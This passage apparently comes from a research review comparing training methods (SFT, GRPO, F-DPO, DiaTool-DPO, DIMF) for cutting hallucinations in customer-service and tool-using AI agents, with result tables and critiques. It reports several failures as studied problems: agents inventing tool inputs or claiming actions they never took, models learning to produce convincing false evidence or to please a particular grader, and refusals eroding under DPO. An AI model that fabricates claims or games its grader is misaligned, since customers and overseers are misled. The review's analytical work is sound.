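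GRPO answers far more requests than SFT, with about the same number of bad answers. It gave an unflagged text answer to 81% of the original requests, compared with 52% for SFT. SFT sent many more conversations elsewhere, probably because T-Tech deleted flagged text answers from the training data but kept all the handoffs and exits, which made up a larger share of the examples as a result. Some of GRPO's extra answers may not help much, though, as its intent match is 9 points lower.

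The two methods also leave different errors behind. An answer can have several flags, so the kinds add up to more than the total.

| Flag | SFT: answers (%) | GRPO: answers (%) | SFT: requests (%) | GRPO: requests (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claim from outside the evidence | 6.0 | 0.8 | 3.6 | 0.7 |
| Distortion of the evidence | 10.2 | 8.0 | 6.1 | 7.1 |
| Contradiction of the evidence | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.2 |
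| Rule violation | 12.2 | 6.3 | 7.3 | 5.6 |
| Any flag | 13.6 | 8.6 | 8.2 | 7.6 |

GRPO nearly eliminated claims from outside the evidence but slightly increased the number of distortions per request. Stoianov and colleagues illustrate the difference with two constructed replies. An SFT agent might promise a bonus within eight days when no source mentions eight days. A GRPO agent might retrieve the rule that a status updates within 96 hours and tell the customer that the bonus will arrive within 96 hours.

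By these figures, at least 8.0% of GRPO's answers distorted the evidence, so at most 0.6% were flagged only for a rule violation. For SFT, that share could be as high as 3.4%. If those answers weren't counted as hallucinations, GRPO's rate would be 8.0–8.6% and SFT's 10.2–13.6%. As a share of all requests, the ranges are 7.1–7.6% for GRPO and 6.1–8.2% for SFT, so it isn't clear which model hallucinated on fewer requests.

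GPT-5.5 also scored replies during GRPO training, so the model could have learned to produce replies that GPT-5.5 in particular scores highly. T-Tech therefore had three other models grade the answers. All three ranked GRPO ahead of SFT, but the share of answers they flagged varied widely. Kimi K3 flagged 1.5% of GRPO's answers and 4.5% of SFT's, while GPT-5.2 flagged 9.5% and 14.5%. People also labelled 1,025 answers, and GPT-5.5 caught 74% of those that at least one person had marked as wrong. The team reviewed all 291 disagreements between GPT-5.5 and the labellers, and found 103 real errors that GPT-5.5 had missed. Another 70 disagreements arose because the labelling software had corrupted currency symbols, which made correct answers look wrong to the labellers.

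### Ideal documents made almost no difference

T-Tech tested whether its support agent hallucinates because search fails to find the right document. On 207 requests that depended on the knowledge base, it replaced the final agent's search results with the correct passages, and the flagged share went from 8.3% to 8.2%. Giving GPT-5.5 the entire knowledge base for its requests lowered its flagged share only from 17.5% to 17.1%.

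Failed searches therefore explain few of the errors that remained after training. The agent usually had the right passage but misread it or applied it to the wrong thing, which fits the high share of distortions. With 207 requests, the test could have missed an effect of a point or two. It also didn't test the effect of missing information that no document contains, such as a customer record the agent isn't allowed to see.

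Retrieval did matter earlier in the project, when some versions of the agent almost stopped searching and answered from memorised patterns. Rewarding them for looking up the relevant sections cut the flagged share from 32.5% to 26.7%, although they also answered fewer requests. Doubling that reward raised the share to 30.7%. A reply could then reach the maximum score with mediocre precision and coverage, which may have weakened the training signal for improving them.

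Reasoning before answering had a larger effect than better documents. The final agent's flagged rate was 8.6% with up to 5,000 reasoning tokens and 15.3% with reasoning switched off. This supports Giga's explanation for its voice agent's hallucinations, although T-Tech's model had learned to answer with reasoning and might have done better without it if trained that way. The delay is acceptable for a chat agent, and T-Tech allows up to 90 seconds for all but the slowest 5% of replies.

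### Live trials

T-Tech compared five systems on live traffic for nine days, randomly assigning 19,118 customers to them. It measured automation as the share of conversations that closed without a human operator.

| System | Automation (%) | Critical errors in reviewed conversations (%) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Older rule-based bot | 63.3 | – | – |
| GPT-5.5 | 85.2 | – | – |
| SFT | 82.2 | 3.1 | 2.1–4.6 |
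| GRPO, rewarded for operator style | 78.6 | 2.8 | 1.8–4.1 |
| GRPO (final) | 84.4 | 0.9 | 0.4–1.8 |

Assessors reviewed 800 conversations for each of the three trained models without knowing which model had written the replies. They also found that 5.0% of SFT's answers and 0.6% of GRPO's made factual claims with no support in the agent's documents and tool results. The ratio is about eight to one, much larger than the ratio for flagged answers on the offline test. The two percentages are close to the offline figures for claims from outside the evidence (6.0% and 0.8%), so the assessors may have counted mainly those claims and fewer distortions.

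The style-rewarded agent learned to match the structure and tone of ideal operator answers. A judge comparing the two GRPO agents against these answers preferred the style-rewarded one 74.2% of the time, excluding ties. But on live traffic, the style-rewarded agent automated fewer conversations than any other trained agent. The offline preference for its style was therefore a poor predictor of whether its replies resolved the customer's request.

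T-Tech then compared the final agent with the older bot for eight days, with about 17,600 conversations for each. Automation rose from 63.3% to 80.8%, a gain of 17.5 points (95% interval 16.4–18.8), and operator time per customer fell by 30.4% (27.1–34.3%).

A conversation can also close because the customer gives up, so T-Tech tracked repeat contact. The share of customers who came back within 48 hours fell from 34.1% to 28.9%, and the share who came back within five days fell from 42.7% to 39.8%. This makes it unlikely that the new agent was merely making customers give up. However, repeat contact is a weak test for hallucinations, because a customer who believes a false promise of a bonus in eight days has no reason to come back within five.

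Experts found at least one consultation error in 25.9% of the older bot's reviewed interactions and 9.3% of the new agent's. Nearly all of this improvement came from a drop in actions unrelated to the customer's needs, from 17.1% to 1.5%, so it is not evidence of fewer hallucinations. Unrelated advice rose from 4.4% to 6.6%, which could be due to chance. In a separate review of 722 of the new agent's conversation segments, 0.7% had a critical error (95% interval 0.3–1.6%), well below T-Tech's limit of 5%. An error counted only if at least three of five assessors chose the same category, which excludes errors noticed by only one or two.

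The eight-day trial compared two complete systems, so it can't isolate the effect of training. The new agent had revised documents, a different design and an extra tool for finding lost applications. It used that tool in 2.0% of conversations, so the tool could explain at most 2 of the 17.5 points. The comparison between SFT and GRPO is better evidence about training, because both used the same base model, documents and tools.

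After the launch, automation stayed between 84% and 88% over four full weeks. Reviewers recorded errors of all kinds in 12.1% of 13,615 consultations, up from 9.3% in the trial, although the mix of requests may have changed.

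## F-DPO and Nemotron 3 Nano: preference training against factual errors and invented tool calls

T-Tech trained its agent by sampling new replies and rewarding the best ones. Preference training is simpler because a team can prepare all the pairs of replies in advance, but it reduces hallucinations only if the chosen replies are the accurate ones. Two experiments tried to ensure this. F-DPO, a variant of DPO, corrects pairs in which the chosen reply is false and the rejected one is true. Nvidia used preference pairs to stop its Nemotron 3 Nano model from calling tools it didn't have. Neither experiment tested a live service agent, nor did the related studies of tool use and translation.

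### Why people may prefer a fluent falsehood

Ordinary preference data comes from people or models picking the better of two replies. *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo, 2023) tested how much factual errors affect such judgements. One group of crowdworkers marked errors in 900 texts, and another rated their overall quality. Refusing to answer lowered the quality rating most, while factual errors lowered it much less.

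Crowdworkers also missed more factual errors when replies were assertive. Hosking and colleagues told models to answer either assertively or cautiously, then checked a sample of the replies themselves. The crowdworkers reported more errors in cautious replies than in normal ones, although the team's own check found fewer. They could therefore prefer a support agent that confidently names a payment date over one that admits it can't see the date.

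Training can strengthen this effect. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) cites work in which models trained on human feedback learned to invent more convincing evidence for wrong answers. Human approval rose, but correctness barely changed.

Not all preference data favours replies that agree with the user. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) looked for a general preference of this kind in three datasets of human judgements and found that it depended on the user's claim and on the instructions to the annotators. A team therefore needs to check its own data.

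### How F-DPO changes the pairs and the loss

Chaduvula, Radwan and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing Hallucinations in LLMs via Factuality-Aware Preference Learning*, started with Skywork Reward-Preference, a public collection of about 80,000 pairs. They prepared it for F-DPO in three steps:

1. GPT-4o-mini labels each reply 0 (factual) or 1 (hallucinated).
2. A language model rewrites correct replies to contain two or three subtle errors while still sounding fluent and confident. These become extra hallucinated replies.
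3. If the chosen reply has the label 1 and the rejected reply has the label 0, the two swap places.

The final dataset has 45,000 pairs. In 20,000 of them, the chosen reply is factual and the rejected one is hallucinated. Both replies are factual in another 15,000 pairs and hallucinated in the remaining 10,000.

"Hallucinated" means something different here than in the rest of this report. GPT-4o-mini receives only a question and a reply, so it checks the reply against general knowledge, not against an agent's evidence. Its instructions also say to label vague or incomplete replies as 1.

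F-DPO then adds a margin to the DPO loss:

$$L = -\log \sigma\big(\beta\,[\,m - \lambda\,\Delta h\,]\big), \qquad \Delta h = h(y^{-}) - h(y^{+})$$

Here *m* is the gap between the log-ratios of the chosen and rejected replies, as in plain DPO, and *h* is a reply's label. The strength of the margin, λ, is 100 in the main experiment. If both replies have the same label, Δ*h* is 0 and the loss equals the plain DPO loss.

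Chaduvula and colleagues give the example of a question about Australia's capital. An annotator may prefer "The capital of Australia is Sydney, its largest and most iconic city" to the plain answer "Canberra". Plain DPO would then make the Sydney answer more likely relative to Canberra. F-DPO swaps the two, so Canberra becomes the chosen reply and Δ*h* is 1 − 0 = 1.

The margin makes training push harder and longer on this pair. The table compares the two losses after the swap, with a β of 0.1 (the paper's list of training settings omits β). "Push" is update strength as a share of its maximum.

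| Gap *m* in favour of Canberra | Plain DPO: loss | Plain DPO: push | F-DPO: loss | F-DPO: push |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (start of training) | 0.69 | 50% | 10.0 | almost 100% |
| 5 | 0.47 | 38% | 9.5 | almost 100% |
| 50 | 0.007 | 0.7% | 5.0 | 99% |
| 100 | 0.00005 | under 0.01% | 0.69 | 50% |

Plain DPO has almost stopped learning from the pair when the gap reaches 50, while F-DPO is still learning from it at nearly full strength. A larger λ would add little, because at the start of training this strength is already 88% of its maximum with a λ of 20 and 99% with a λ of 50. This fits the experiments, where results were similar for any λ between 50 and 100.

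The margin helps even without flipping, because it keeps misordered pairs from having much effect on training. If Sydney remains the chosen reply, Δ*h* is −1 and the bracket starts at +100, so the pair contributes almost nothing. Flipping makes these pairs useful for training. On the largest model, Qwen2.5-14B, the hallucination rate was 8.0% with plain DPO, 3.6% with flipping alone, 3.2% with the margin alone and 0.8% with both.

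### Results on seven models

Chaduvula and colleagues tested F-DPO on seven open-weight models with 1 to 14 billion parameters, comparing it with plain DPO and with the original instruction-tuned models. They used held-out prompts from their own dataset and 805 prompts from AlpacaEval, a public benchmark. GPT-4o-mini scored each answer from 0 to 10 for factual accuracy, and answers below 5 counted as hallucinations.

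| Model | Own test: original (%) | Plain DPO | F-DPO | AlpacaEval: original (%) | Plain DPO | F-DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 43.2 | 40.0 | 30.0 | 11.0 | 15.0 | 9.0 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 9.8 | 14.2 | 11.6 | 4.4 | 6.2 | 4.5 |
| Qwen2-7B | 18.2 | 23.8 | 8.2 | 2.0 | 2.4 | 1.4 |
| Qwen3-8B | 42.4 | 30.2 | 8.4 | 1.7 | 2.0 | 3.0 |
| Llama-3-8B | 25.8 | 29.0 | 15.4 | 2.0 | 2.9 | 2.1 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 7.2 | 9.2 | 6.8 | 2.3 | 1.3 | 1.1 |
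| Qwen2.5-14B | 7.2 | 8.0 | 0.8 | 0.9 | 1.8 | 0.8 |

Plain DPO raised the hallucination rate of five of the seven models on the team's own test, which supports the worry about ordinary preference data. F-DPO did better than plain DPO on all seven. The paper's claim that F-DPO improves on every original model is wrong, because Gemma-2-2B's hallucination rate rose from 9.8% to 11.6% with F-DPO.

Qwen3-8B improved the most, with its hallucination rate falling from 42.4% to 8.4%, but its starting rate looks odd. The original model did about as badly as a Llama model an eighth of its size, yet on AlpacaEval the same judge flagged only 1.7% of its answers. The judge also rated 49.2% of the original model's answers on the team's own test as not helpful enough. Perhaps Qwen3-8B wrote so much reasoning that some answers were cut short. If so, part of the improvement came from finishing answers rather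 than from getting facts right.

The judge was also lenient. It was told it is "NOT a harsh critic", and an answer that is "generally factual but containing some issues" scores 6 or 7, which doesn't count as a hallucination. So when the hallucination rate is 8.4%, some of the other 91.6% of answers may still contain errors. The judge's scores correlated well with human ratings on a sample (0.8), but the judge, GPT-4o-mini, also labelled the training data, so the models may have learned its preferences.

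### Helpfulness, refusals and other data

F-DPO made answers more helpful on the team's own test, according to the same judge. The average score rose for all seven models, with Qwen3-8B's going from 4.8 to 7.1 out of 10. On AlpacaEval, helpfulness hardly changed for most models. The exception was Qwen3-8B, whose share of inadequate answers rose from 4.0% to 6.0%.

The paper reports no refusal rate, although refusals probably affected the results. In one of its examples, a user asks for a guide to breaking a government agency's encryption. The model trained with plain DPO complies, and the judge gives it a factuality score of 1 because the answer "promotes illegal and unethical actions". The F-DPO model refuses and scores 9. So the measured hallucination rate can fall because a model refuses more harmful requests, even if it makes as many factual errors in its other answers.

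The team also doesn't report answer length, though it describes F-DPO's answers on one test as more cautious and concise. Length matters because a shorter answer contains fewer claims that could be wrong.

Most of the improvement did not transfer to AlpacaEval. Compared with the original models, F-DPO lowered the rate for four and raised it for three, mostly by small amounts. Qwen3-8B's increase from 1.7% to 3.0% is about ten answers, which could be chance. On TruthfulQA, a multiple-choice test of common misconceptions, F-DPO raised Qwen2.5-14B's accuracy from 50.0% to 58.5%, while plain DPO lowered it to 47.2%. That is better evidence of transfer, but choosing a true answer from a list is easier than writing one.

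### Nemotron 3 Nano: calling tools that nobody provided

Nvidia's experiment targeted a much narrower error. *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025), the technical report on an open-weight model with 31.6 billion parameters, defines a tool hallucination as any attempt to call a tool when the system message declares none. For example, the model might try to run Python code while solving a mathematics problem. A tool call makes no claim to a customer, so this isn't a hallucination in the sense used for service agents.

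The training data came from 1,000 mathematics problems and 1,000 multiple-choice science questions. The model wrote 32 solutions to each, and Nvidia turned these into about 50,000 preference samples of three kinds:

- **No tools:** the system message offers no tools, and a correct solution beats an incorrect one.
- **With tools:** tools are available, and again only the correctness of the answer matters.
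- **Hallucination penalty:** the system message offers no tools, and any solution with a tool call is rejected.

The loss combined three terms:

$$L = 1.0\,L_{\text{DPO}} + 0.2\,L_{\text{SFT}} + 0.05\,L_{\text{KL}}$$

The SFT term stabilises the model's outputs, and the KL term penalises moving too far from the starting model. Training ran for only 50 steps of 128 samples each, or 6,400 samples. Nvidia found that 10,000 samples or fewer worked about as well as the full set.

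| Benchmark, without tools | Tool hallucination before DPO (%) | After DPO (%) | Accuracy before DPO (%) | After DPO (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA (graduate-level science questions) | 8.33 | 0.7 | 65.15 | 69.19 |
| AIME25 (competition mathematics) | 1.25 | 0 | 80.88 | 84.58 |

Fewer useless tool calls may explain some of the accuracy gain on GPQA, but they can't explain all of the gain on AIME25, where accuracy rose by 3.7 points and tool hallucinations fell by only 1.25 points. The preference labels also rewarded correct answers, which probably helped. Nvidia gives no error bars, and if it used the common 198-question version of GPQA, the gain is only eight more correct answers.

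Nvidia did not rely on DPO for the released model because reinforcement learning had already achieved comparable results. Part of the reinforcement learning used about 1,000 simulated banking conversations, with tasks such as helping a customer unblock a credit card. The reward depended on the final state of the database, so it would not have penalised a false statement to the customer.

Both benchmarks ran without tools, so they also don't show whether DPO made the model reluctant to use tools when it had them. Yin, Sha and colleagues (2025) tested for this in *The Reasoning Trap* and found a clear drawback. They asked a 7-billion-parameter model 296 questions that needed a tool, such as the current time in a particular village, and gave it either no tool or an irrelevant one. A typical failure was to invent both a tool and its output, which is similar to a service agent falsely claiming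 to have checked an order.

| Version of the model | Hallucinated with no tool (%) | Hallucinated with an irrelevant tool (%) | Score on tool-use tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before tool training | 34.8 | 54.7 | 0.22 |
| Tool training without reasoning | 41.4 | 63.6 | 0.28 |
| Tool training with reasoning | 90.2 | 100.0 | 0.45 |
| The same, with an instruction not to use missing tools | 87.5 | 98.9 | 0.44 |
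| The same, then DPO | 55.8 | 71.4 | 0.34 |

DPO cut hallucinations far more than the instruction did, but it made the model worse at using real tools, even though half of the scenarios in the preference data were meant to prevent this. In those scenarios, the rejected response was a refusal when the right tool was available. In the table, every version with a higher task score also hallucinates more. DPO therefore seems to have undone some of the tool training rather than taught the model to recognize when a tool is missing.

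### Why a false refund promise is harder to label

A simple program can detect an invented tool call by comparing the tool's name with a list. *ToolRLA* (2026) describes an agent that does this before every call. If the name isn't on the list, the agent gets an error message with the valid names and can try again. This check, combined with GRPO and training examples of such recoveries, cut invented calls from about 8% to under 1%. Even without training, the check stops invented calls from reaching the company's systems.

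Checking a list can't show whether the statement "You're within the 30 days, so we can refund opened headphones" is true. F-DPO's labeller isn't given the shop's policy, and it could easily label the promise factual because many shops accept opened items.

The reply also mixes a false claim with a true one, that the customer is within the 30 days. If DPO rejects the whole reply, it makes the true part less likely too. *Mask-DPO* (Gu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) argues that labels for whole replies add noise for this reason, and labels each sentence instead.

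A team could avoid most of the labelling by inserting errors into good replies, as F-DPO does, because it would then know which reply is wrong. But the inserted errors may not resemble the ones its agent makes. *RewardBench 2* (2025), a test of the scoring models used in training, found that errors made on request were easier to spot than natural ones.

### Apple's translation study

*Mitigating Hallucinated Translations in Large Language Models with Hallucination-focused Preference Optimization* (Tang, Chatterjee and Garg, 2025), from Apple and Boston University, instead builds preference pairs from a model's own errors. The researchers had a 7-billion-parameter model translate 27 million English sentences into five languages, and an automatic detector flagged about 16,800 translations as largely unrelated to the original. For nearly all of these, the researchers found a better translation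 among new samples from the same model and paired it with the flagged one.

Training on these pairs cut the average hallucination rate by 96%, from 0.127% of sentences to 0.005%. The rate also fell by 89% in three languages that were not in the new training data. Translation quality dropped slightly but almost recovered when the team added pairs about general quality.

These errors were unusually easy to recognise. Depending on the language, 58% to 86% of them repeated the same words in a loop. With a stricter detector that also flagged milder errors, the reduction was 75%. A false refund promise is fluent and on topic, so a detector of this kind would probably miss it.

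The study also shows that training on the preference loss alone is risky. Without a supervised term, the average hallucination rate rose to 3.556%. Nearly all of that came from Russian, where about 18% of translations failed, while errors in the other four languages fell by about 90%. A likely cause is that training lowered the probability of both translations in a pair, which the DPO loss also allows. Supervised training alone, on the good translations, lowered the rate only to 0.078%, while combining it with the preference loss lowered the rate to 0.005%. Nvidia's loss also includes a supervised term, but F-DPO's does not.

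### OpenAI's advice on when to use DPO

OpenAI's *Fine-Tuning Techniques* (2025) recommends DPO for subjective qualities such as tone and politeness, but advises against it for completely new tasks or those where people have no clear preference. It suggests reinforcement learning when a grader can measure success, and Nvidia relied on that method for its released model. False refund promises don't clearly belong with either the subjective qualities or the gradable tasks, because whether a promise is false has a right answer, but a grader can find it only with the company's rules and records.

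The guide's example shows how training for tone could encourage hallucinations. It creates 500 pairs for a fictional company's support agent, each with an "outrageously friendly" chosen reply and a blunt rejected one. The starting questions cover topics such as the length of the warranty and the return policy for damaged items, but the model that writes the replies never receives a policy. Any warranty period in a chosen reply would therefore be invented, and the grader would not penalise it, because it scores only energy and friendliness. A company using this method should include its real policy in the context and check the chosen replies for unsupported claims before training on them.

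## DiaTool-DPO, DIMF and complaint handling: preference training on test dialogues

F-DPO was trained on general questions, and Nemotron on mathematics and science problems. Three other teams used DPO on conversations closer to a service agent's work, in which the agent has to collect missing details, search for a hotel or calm an angry customer. DPO improved most of their scores, but few of them measure hallucination, and all three teams tested on benchmarks rather than live customers.

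### DiaTool-DPO: ask, act or decline

A customer who writes "Cancel my order" may have three open orders. The agent should ask which one, but it may instead pick an order number and carry on. Jung, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *DiaTool-DPO*, tried to train this habit out of models at Kakao, a South Korean internet company. They describe a conversation as a path through five states:

1. **Initial:** the agent has not yet chosen a tool.
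2. **Details missing:** the agent knows which tool it needs but lacks some of the required inputs.
3. **Details complete:** the agent has everything it needs to call the tool.
4. **Waiting:** the agent has called the tool.
5. **Complete:** the tool has returned a result for the agent to report.

The right path depends on the customer's first message. In the paper's example, the agent has a tool that calculates a trip's fuel cost from the distance, the car's fuel efficiency and the fuel price.

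| First message | Right path | What the agent does in the rejected conversation | Pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gives all three numbers | 1→3→4→5 | Asks for details it already has | 5,181 |
| | | Declines | 2,652 |
| Gives no numbers | 1→2→3→4→5 | Calls the tool before it has all the details | 5,181 |
| | | Declines | 2,651 |
| Asks how far Tokyo is from Seoul | 1→1 (decline) | Calls a tool anyway | 1,129 |

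Each pair consists of two whole conversations that share only the tool list and the customer's first message. The team built the pairs without human labeling. They took complete requests from a public dataset and had GPT-4 Turbo remove details from the first message and add the questions and answers needed to recover them. To create requests that the agent should decline, they deleted the right tool from the list. A conversation that suits one type of request serves as the rejected conversation for another.

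Conversations differ in length, which can distort the DPO loss. When details are missing, the chosen conversation is usually longer because it includes questions asking for them. Jung and colleagues therefore give early turns more weight and make the weights in each conversation add up to 1. In a three-turn conversation, the weights are 41%, 35% and 24%. They also subtract a margin from the reward gap between the two conversations, so that each pair keeps influencing training for longer, as in F-DPO.

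They tested the result on *FunctionChat-Bench* (Lee, Seo and colleagues, 2024), a Korean benchmark with 45 conversations and 200 agent turns to grade. The table gives the percentage of turns that passed. The first four rows use Llama 3 8B.

| Model | Calls the right tool correctly | Reports the tool's result | Asks for missing details | Declines unavailable requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 84.3 | 95.7 | 63.9 | 82.6 |
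| SFT, then more SFT on the chosen conversations | 45.7 | 90.0 | 80.6 | 91.3 |
| SFT, then DPO without the weights and margin | 85.7 | 94.3 | 80.6 | 87.0 |
| SFT, then DiaTool-DPO | 85.7 | 92.9 | 91.7 | 91.3 |
| GPT-4o | 91.4 | 92.6 | 97.2 | 100 |

The second row is the most useful comparison, because that model was trained on the same good conversations but no rejected ones. It learned to ask for missing details, but its correct tool calls fell by almost half. Jung and colleagues think SFT doesn't teach a model when to ask and when to act. Rejected conversations teach this distinction, because some contain needless questions.

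The benchmark has only 36 turns that test for missing details and 23 that test for unavailable requests. On the missing-detail turns, DiaTool-DPO raised the number of passes from 23 to 33, which is unlikely to be chance, although each figure comes from a single training run. On the unavailable-request turns, passes rose from 19 to 21. When the team trained Kakao's own 8-billion-parameter model, passes on those turns fell from 21 to 19. Both changes are too small to interpret. The paper also states that a 3.1-billion-parameter model improved on every measure, but that model's score for unavailable requests did not change and its score for tool calls fell.

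### How a guessed detail becomes a false claim

In an English example from Jung and colleagues, a user asked for help converting dollars to euros without giving an amount. The SFT model called the converter with 1,000 dollars, while the DiaTool-DPO model asked how much the user wanted to convert.

The guess is hard to notice afterwards, because the converter returns a correct result for 1,000 dollars and the agent can report it accurately. Similarly, if the agent guesses which of the three open orders to cancel, the tool cancels that order, and "I've cancelled your order" matches the log. But nothing in the conversation showed that the customer meant that order, so both the cancellation and the agent's claim about it are unsupported.

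A guessed tool input can also produce a false "nothing found" result. *The Semantic Training Gap* (2026) describes an agent that answered questions about factory data. When someone asked about quality problems at a bonding station, the agent made up a plausible identifier for the station. The search returned no rows, and the agent reported that quality there was excellent. In a controlled test of 72 tool calls, the model invented 43% of the identifiers. A judge that compared only the empty result with the reply could have missed this error, so the judge also has to check where each tool input came from.

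### DIMF: three agents trained on their own mistakes

Feng, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Empowering LLMs in Task-Oriented Dialogues*, divided a service agent's work among three smaller agents. Their system, DIMF, uses Qwen2.5-7B for each:

- The **intent agent** decides which service the customer wants, such as a restaurant search.
- The **slot agent** extracts the details for the database search, including any from earlier turns that still apply.
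- The **response agent** writes the reply from the search results.

The team first fine-tuned all three agents on MultiWOZ's training conversations, then ran them on its validation set and collected their mistakes. For the intent and slot agents, the team paired each wrong output (rejected) with the correct one (chosen). Replies have no single correct wording, so the team sorted them by BLEU, which measures how closely a text's wording matches a human's.

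Training all three agents with DPO raised the success rate from 75.4% to 82.8% of conversations. A conversation succeeds if the system offers a suitable option for each service and mentions every kind of detail the customer asked for. Most of the gain came from the slot agent.

Those figures are for a corrected version of the training data. When the team trained only on the agents' own mistakes, several services got worse. The table gives each service's success rate. Each stage starts from the rebalanced version of the previous one.

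| Training | Attractions (%) | Hotels (%) | Restaurants (%) | Taxis (%) | Trains (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT only | 83.2 | 74.8 | 85.3 | 85.1 | 78.1 |
| Intent agent: DPO on own mistakes | 71.0 | 75.2 | 79.1 | 73.3 | 80.0 |
| Intent agent: rebalanced DPO | 83.7 | 76.7 | 85.3 | 86.0 | 78.4 |
| Slot agent: DPO on own mistakes | 69.4 | 73.1 | 73.3 | 79.1 | 71.9 |
| Slot agent: rebalanced DPO | 90.2 | 83.6 | 89.7 | 88.2 | 83.2 |
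| Response agent: DPO on own mistakes | 90.2 | 83.1 | 89.0 | 89.6 | 82.7 |
| Response agent: rebalanced DPO | 90.2 | 84.0 | 89.7 | 89.6 | 83.2 |

DPO on the intent agent's mistakes lowered success by 12 points for attractions and taxis and by 6 for restaurants. Most of the agent's mistakes after SFT were on hotel and train requests, so the chosen answer in the resulting pairs was often "hotel" or "train", and the rejected answer was mostly one of the other three services. Feng and colleagues think the agent learned to avoid those three services even when they were correct. The slot agent's mistakes were also unevenly distributed, and training on them worsened results for all five services.

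Their remedy, Data Distribution Adaptation, adds artificial mistakes until the rejected answers have the same mix of categories as the SFT data. For the intent agent, they replaced correct services with random wrong ones. For the slot agent, they swapped in other values from the conversation or deleted values. The method removed nearly all of the losses. It also gave the agents more training pairs, so the better balance may not explain the whole improvement.

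An average can hide this kind of damage, so the first round of DPO would look like a small success if a company's agent handled mostly hotel and train requests.

### When the chosen reply becomes less likely

Feng and colleagues also found that the slot agent became less likely to give the correct answers in its training pairs during DPO on its own mistakes. The average log-ratio of these chosen answers fell below zero. Rebalancing the data prevented this.

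The DPO loss permits such a fall as long as the rejected reply falls further. Here is an invented example with a β of 0.1:

| | Chosen reply | Rejected reply |
|---|---|---|
| Log-probability before DPO | −20 | −22 |
| Log-probability after DPO | −25 | −60 |
| Log-ratio | −5 | −38 |

Before training, both log-ratios are 0 and the loss is 0.693. Afterwards, the gap is −5 − (−38) = 33, and the loss is:

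$$L = -\log \sigma(0.1 \times 33) = -\log \sigma(3.3) \approx 0.036$$

The loss has fallen by 95%, but the chosen reply is about 150 times less likely than before (e⁵ ≈ 148).

*On the Sparsity of Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) reports that when a small model trained on the same 100 pairs for 1,000 rounds, the average log-probability of the chosen replies fell from −247 to −308, and that of the rejected replies fell from −259 to −437. Ordinary training repeats the data far less, but the fall occurs there too.

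Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Unintentional Unalignment*, call it likelihood displacement and trace it to pairs that the model represents in similar ways. An update that makes the rejected reply less likely then drags the chosen one down too. They measure the similarity with a score:

$$\text{CHES} = \langle H^{+}, H^{-} \rangle - \lVert H^{+} \rVert^{2}$$

*H*⁺ and *H*⁻ are the sums of the model's internal vectors over the words of the chosen and rejected replies. The first term is large when the two sums point in the same direction, and the second subtracts the squared length of *H*⁺. The pairs with the highest scores contributed most to the fall.

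The harm depends on which replies gain the lost probability. Razin and colleagues trained a small model, OLMo-1B, to prefer "Yes" to "No". The probability of "Yes" fell from 0.96 to as low as 0.27, but much of the lost probability went to variants such as "yes", which is harmless. When they trained the model to prefer "No" to "Never", the probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to 0.01 and the probability of "Yes", the opposite answer, rose. In a larger experiment, they trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct to refuse unsafe requests, and its refusal rate dropped from 74.4% to 33.4%.

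Targeted pairs for a service agent may be especially prone to this, because they often differ in only one fact. In the headphones example, both replies discuss opened headphones and the 30-day limit. If both lose probability, the model might more often say it will check with a colleague, or it might promise a full refund. Razin and colleagues found that shared wording predicted the problem poorly, so a team can't identify the risky pairs just by reading them, but it can track the probability of the chosen replies during training. Removing the pairs with high CHES scores prevented the loss of refusals and worked better than adding a supervised term for the chosen replies.

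### Complaint handling with 1,018 hand-picked pairs

In *Can LLM Agents Resolve Service Failures?*, Ng, Hong and colleagues (2026) built a test of complaint handling from public complaints to airlines, hotels, restaurants, shops and delivery or ride-hailing companies. A language model plays the customer and gradually reveals the details of the complaint. The agent can offer refunds, compensation for losses, and up to $200 in goodwill credit.

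Many agents offered money before they understood the complaint. In 92% of conversations, Qwen3-32B offered a goodwill payment in its first reply, when the customer had disclosed less than a fifth of the relevant facts.

The team trained a smaller model, Qwen3-8B, to handle complaints better. For SFT, they chose 5,125 example replies from conversations that had scored well in the main experiments. The SFT model then wrote five candidate replies at selected points in other conversations, and the team hand-picked 1,018 preference pairs to target weaknesses such as offering money too early. GPT-5 rated the results from 1 to 5 on each of three kinds of fairness.

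| Outcome | Qwen3-8B | After SFT | After SFT and DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fair treatment of the customer | 2.85 | 3.39 | 3.69 |
| Fair process | 2.76 | 3.34 | 3.46 |
| Fair outcome | 3.23 | 3.68 | 3.60 |
| Average of the three | 2.95 | 3.47 | 3.58 |
| Customers who accepted the handling (%) | 78.6 | 90.7 | 95.8 |
| Customers who gave up (%) | 21.4 | 9.3 | 4.2 |
| Average goodwill offered ($) | 86.25 | 51.05 | 44.59 |

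SFT accounts for about four fifths of the rise in the average score. DPO mainly improved how the agent treated customers, and it more than halved the share who gave up. The small drop in fair outcomes could be noise, because other models' scores on that measure varied by a similar amount when the team reran the test.

The study doesn't include a model with extra SFT on the 1,018 chosen replies, so it can't show how much the rejected replies contributed. GPT-5 scored the conversations and, in the main experiments, also played the customer. Its scores agreed well with human ratings (correlations of about 0.8), but those ratings covered other agents' conversations, and DPO may have taught this agent habits that GPT-5 scores highly.

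### Which scores count hallucinations

Only some of the DiaTool-DPO scores come close to measuring hallucination directly.

| Study | Score | Does it count hallucinations? |
|---|---|---|
| **DiaTool-DPO** | Reports the tool's result | Mostly: it fails replies that change the result, but also irrelevant ones |
| | Asks for missing details | Partly: it fails invented inputs, but also calls to the wrong tool |
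| | Declines unavailable requests | Partly: it fails false claims of ability, but also needless tool calls |
| | Calls the right tool correctly | Partly: it fails invented inputs, but also formatting errors |
| **DIMF** | Success rate and BLEU | No |
| **Complaint handling** | Fairness, acceptance and goodwill | No |

The most direct of these scores, for reporting the tool's result, fell from 95.7% to 92.9% with DiaTool-DPO, a difference of about two turns. The missing-details score improved, and it covers some serious errors. In one example from Lee, Seo and colleagues, a model told a user that it had set up a countdown to a wedding, with 101 days left, although it had not called the tool. But Jung and colleagues do not report how many of the ten extra passes replaced an invented input rather than some other error.

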